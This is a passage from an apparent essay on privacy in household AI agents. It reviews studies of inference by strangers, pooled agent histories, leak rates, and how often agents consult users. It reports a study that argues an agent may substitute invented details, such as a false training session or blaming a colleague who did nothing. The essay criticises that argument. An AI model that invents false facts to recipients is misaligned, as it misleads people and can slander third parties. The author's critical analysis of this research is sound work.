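| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1%, 65.9% | 96.6%, 52.9% | 89.9%, 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5%, 63.6% | 94.2%, 61.6% | 88.0%, 66.3% |

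An agent reasoning alone has to suspect any question that might be part of a pattern, so it refuses more harmless questions than pooled agents do. In the scenario about company-funded flights to Honolulu, agents reasoning alone revealed who had flown and then refused every later question. The pooled agents also answered the question about payments and refused only when asked for names and approvals.

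Pooling wasn't the best defence for every model. Patil and colleagues average the two percentages into a balanced score, and on GPT-5, pooling scored 77.2%, slightly below reasoning about the asker's aims (77.9%) and agents keeping their own history of questions (78.0%). With only 119 scenarios, such small differences mean little. More importantly, all these defences gave the agents the sensitive combinations in advance. The experiment therefore shows that agents can notice when a stranger is close to inferring a secret they have been warned about. A family would have to tell its agents beforehand that facts about the dog, the heating and the groceries are sensitive in combination.

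Pooling also creates a privacy risk. The heating agent has no information about the dog until the agents pool their histories. After that, every agent holds everything that any of them has told the buyer, so someone who breaks into the least secure one gets all three facts. Patil and colleagues count only what the questioner learns through the conversation, so their scores don't include this risk. The shared memories that Gupta and colleagues tested give reason for caution, because they made more facts available to the wrong coworkers.

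A single agent's log of its own messages records who has been talking to whom, though it adds few other facts if the agent already reads everything. The log would include a wife's messages to a divorce solicitor, and her husband could ask the agent what she has been doing. The family would be safer with a separate checker that has no other tools and lets nobody browse its log. The checker could receive a draft and a recipient's name and return only "send" or "revise". It could also delete facts about a holiday once the family is home, although facts about an illness may stay sensitive for years.

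Developers have to test how much each component should see, using the model that will run the system. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divided the job of summarising a meeting among an extractor that lists what happened, a checker that separates private items from public ones, and an executor that writes the summary. The summary had to leave out a secret about somebody who joined the meeting late. With Llama 3.1 70B, summaries leaked the secret 24.0% of the time when the checker passed on everything with the private items labelled, but only 3.0% when it passed on the public items alone. With GPT-4o, they leaked it 5.0% of the time when the executor saw the labelled private items and 15.0% when it didn't, though that difference is small enough to be chance. Hiding private items from the executor helps only if the checker sorts them correctly.

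### Leaving it out, being vague or saying something else

An agent that decides not to answer the buyer's question still has to reply. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of replying. Suppose an employee needs time off for a job interview. The employee's agent can omit the reason, generalise it to something like "a personal commitment", or substitute a false one, such as a training session.

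The researchers tested these strategies with seven models in 792 scenarios. A model playing the recipient asked two follow-up questions, without being told to look for secrets. Another model then read the conversation and guessed each private detail, scoring 1 for the exact detail, 0.5 for the right category and 0 otherwise. A judge rated how well the conversation served the user's goal and the recipient's needs.

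| Reply | Leakage score | Usefulness | Exact details recovered from the first reply | Exact details recovered after the follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.294 | 0.952 | 27.4% | 33.6% |
| Omits | 0.165 | 0.824 | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Generalises | 0.237 | 0.806 | 13.7% | 25.5% |
| Substitutes | 0.216 | 0.938 | 15.2% | 19.1% |

Vague answers did badly because they sounded evasive. They tend to make people ask for more, and the models often responded with something closer to the truth. Omission also prompted questions, but it still leaked least by the end. Substitution held up best under questioning and kept nearly all the usefulness, so it had the highest combined score in Xiao and colleagues' evaluation, which multiplies usefulness by one minus the leakage.

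The usefulness figures probably overstate how useful substitution is. The judge saw the user's goal, the recipient's needs and the conversation, but not the true facts, so it couldn't lower an answer's score for being false. For example, a landlord who asked for a tenant's salary and got an invented number would appear satisfied.

Xiao and colleagues argue that substitution is disclosure management, not deception, because users may control what others learn about them and the recipient still gets everything needed to act. For example, a manager has to arrange cover for an absence whatever the reason. They limit the method to facts about the user, and exclude medical, legal and safety-critical settings where someone needs the truth. They compare substitution to telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of a therapy session, and to pseudonymisation, which the GDPR recognises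 as a safeguard.

These comparisons don't support the method very well. Calling a therapy session a personal appointment is true, but the training session never happened. Pseudonymisation under the GDPR means processing personal data so that nobody can tell whose it is without additional information kept separately. It doesn't involve telling a correspondent something false.

Their own illustration also breaks their limits. Somebody asks a partner about trouble at work involving a colleague, James Peterson, who has received a formal warning. The substituting agent replies that the partner has mixed up the names, blames a Michael Torres and invents a lesser offence for him. This lie is about someone other than the user, tells the partner that a correct memory is wrong, and slanders Michael Torres if the firm employs someone by that name. The generalised reply in the same example leaked nothing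 and received the same top score for usefulness, so the lie's only advantage was that it was harder to detect.

For a household, the practical objections are as serious as the moral one. An agent that tells the buyer the groceries are coming tomorrow has to remember the story and keep it consistent, and the buyer may still learn the truth if he meets the neighbour. If people learn that household agents invent details, they will also doubt the true ones, including the kennel dates. Xiao and colleagues reply that omission and vagueness raise the same concern about trust, but leaving something out doesn't make the rest of the message unreliable.

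A family would probably lose little by giving up substitution. In the experiment, differences between scenarios accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the combined score, and the choice of strategy for 1.0%. Some requests, such as asking an employer for flexible hours during chemotherapy, reveal the secret however the agent words them. In other cases, the agent can say something else that is true. When the buyer asks about deliveries, it can reply that there is room for his van and ask what time he would like to come. If he repeats the question, it can give the same refusal it gives strangers all year.

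### When to ask, and whom

PrivacyFlow can also ask the user to decide. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in 3.1% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.3% and GPT-5.4 in 89.4%. Staab and colleagues rescored the results, counting a task as private and useful whenever the user had approved a consultation. This raised the share of GPT-5.4's sequences that had no leak and were at least half completed from 69.9% to 98.2%.

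That score is weak evidence of GPT-5.4's judgement. An agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score from a user who always agreed, and the user here was a model that mostly accepted the agent's plans. A real parent might reject some plans, or approve a bad one without reading it.

For a family with 12 errands a day, these rates would mean about 11 questions a day from GPT-5.4, three from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one every two or three days from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most parents would probably put up with two or three questions a day if the answers clearly mattered. With 11, they would be doing much of the work they had delegated, and many would start tapping "yes" out of habit. But an agent that asks fewer questions may be failing to notice when it needs permission. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 5.0% of tasks even with PrivacyFlow, compared with 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

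How the agent words a question matters as much as how many it asks. A parent asked "May I tell the buyer when the groceries are coming?" will probably agree. The agent should instead ask about what the buyer could conclude: "He already knows that the dog is in kennels and the heating is low. If I give him the grocery date, he'll probably realise you're away. Should I?" This takes the parent a few seconds longer to read, but it gives them what they need to decide. The agent could also collect non-urgent questions and send them in one message in the evening.

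Asking the user is the wrong solution when the fact is about somebody else. Under PrivacyFlow's rules, a request to contact someone authorises the agent to send only the minimum that the message needs, not extra facts about other people. If the remaining risk to another person is high, the system blocks the disclosure, however useful it would be. This is a sensible default, since a parent can't consent on the cleaner's behalf. But it depends on the earlier phases to recognise a legitimate need. If a firefighter asks whether the grandmother upstairs can walk, the agent should answer, so it has to rate that disclosure as low-risk.

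When there is time, the agent should ask the person the fact is about, if that person can decide and the agent can reach them privately. For a young child, it would normally ask a parent, and for a grandfather with advanced dementia, whoever makes decisions about his care. Teenagers should usually be asked first about their own health and friendships, except when somebody is in danger. If the agent can't easily ask someone, such as a plumber, it should leave out any information about them that the task doesn't need.

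Even a request for permission can disclose the secret. Suppose the school wants to know why a daughter has missed swimming, and the agent has inferred from her pharmacy orders that she is pregnant. If it asks her father whether it may tell the school about the pregnancy, he learns of it from the question. If it tells him it has to check with her first, he learns there is something to hide. The agent should ask the daughter privately what she wants the school to know and, until she answers, tell the school only that she was absent.
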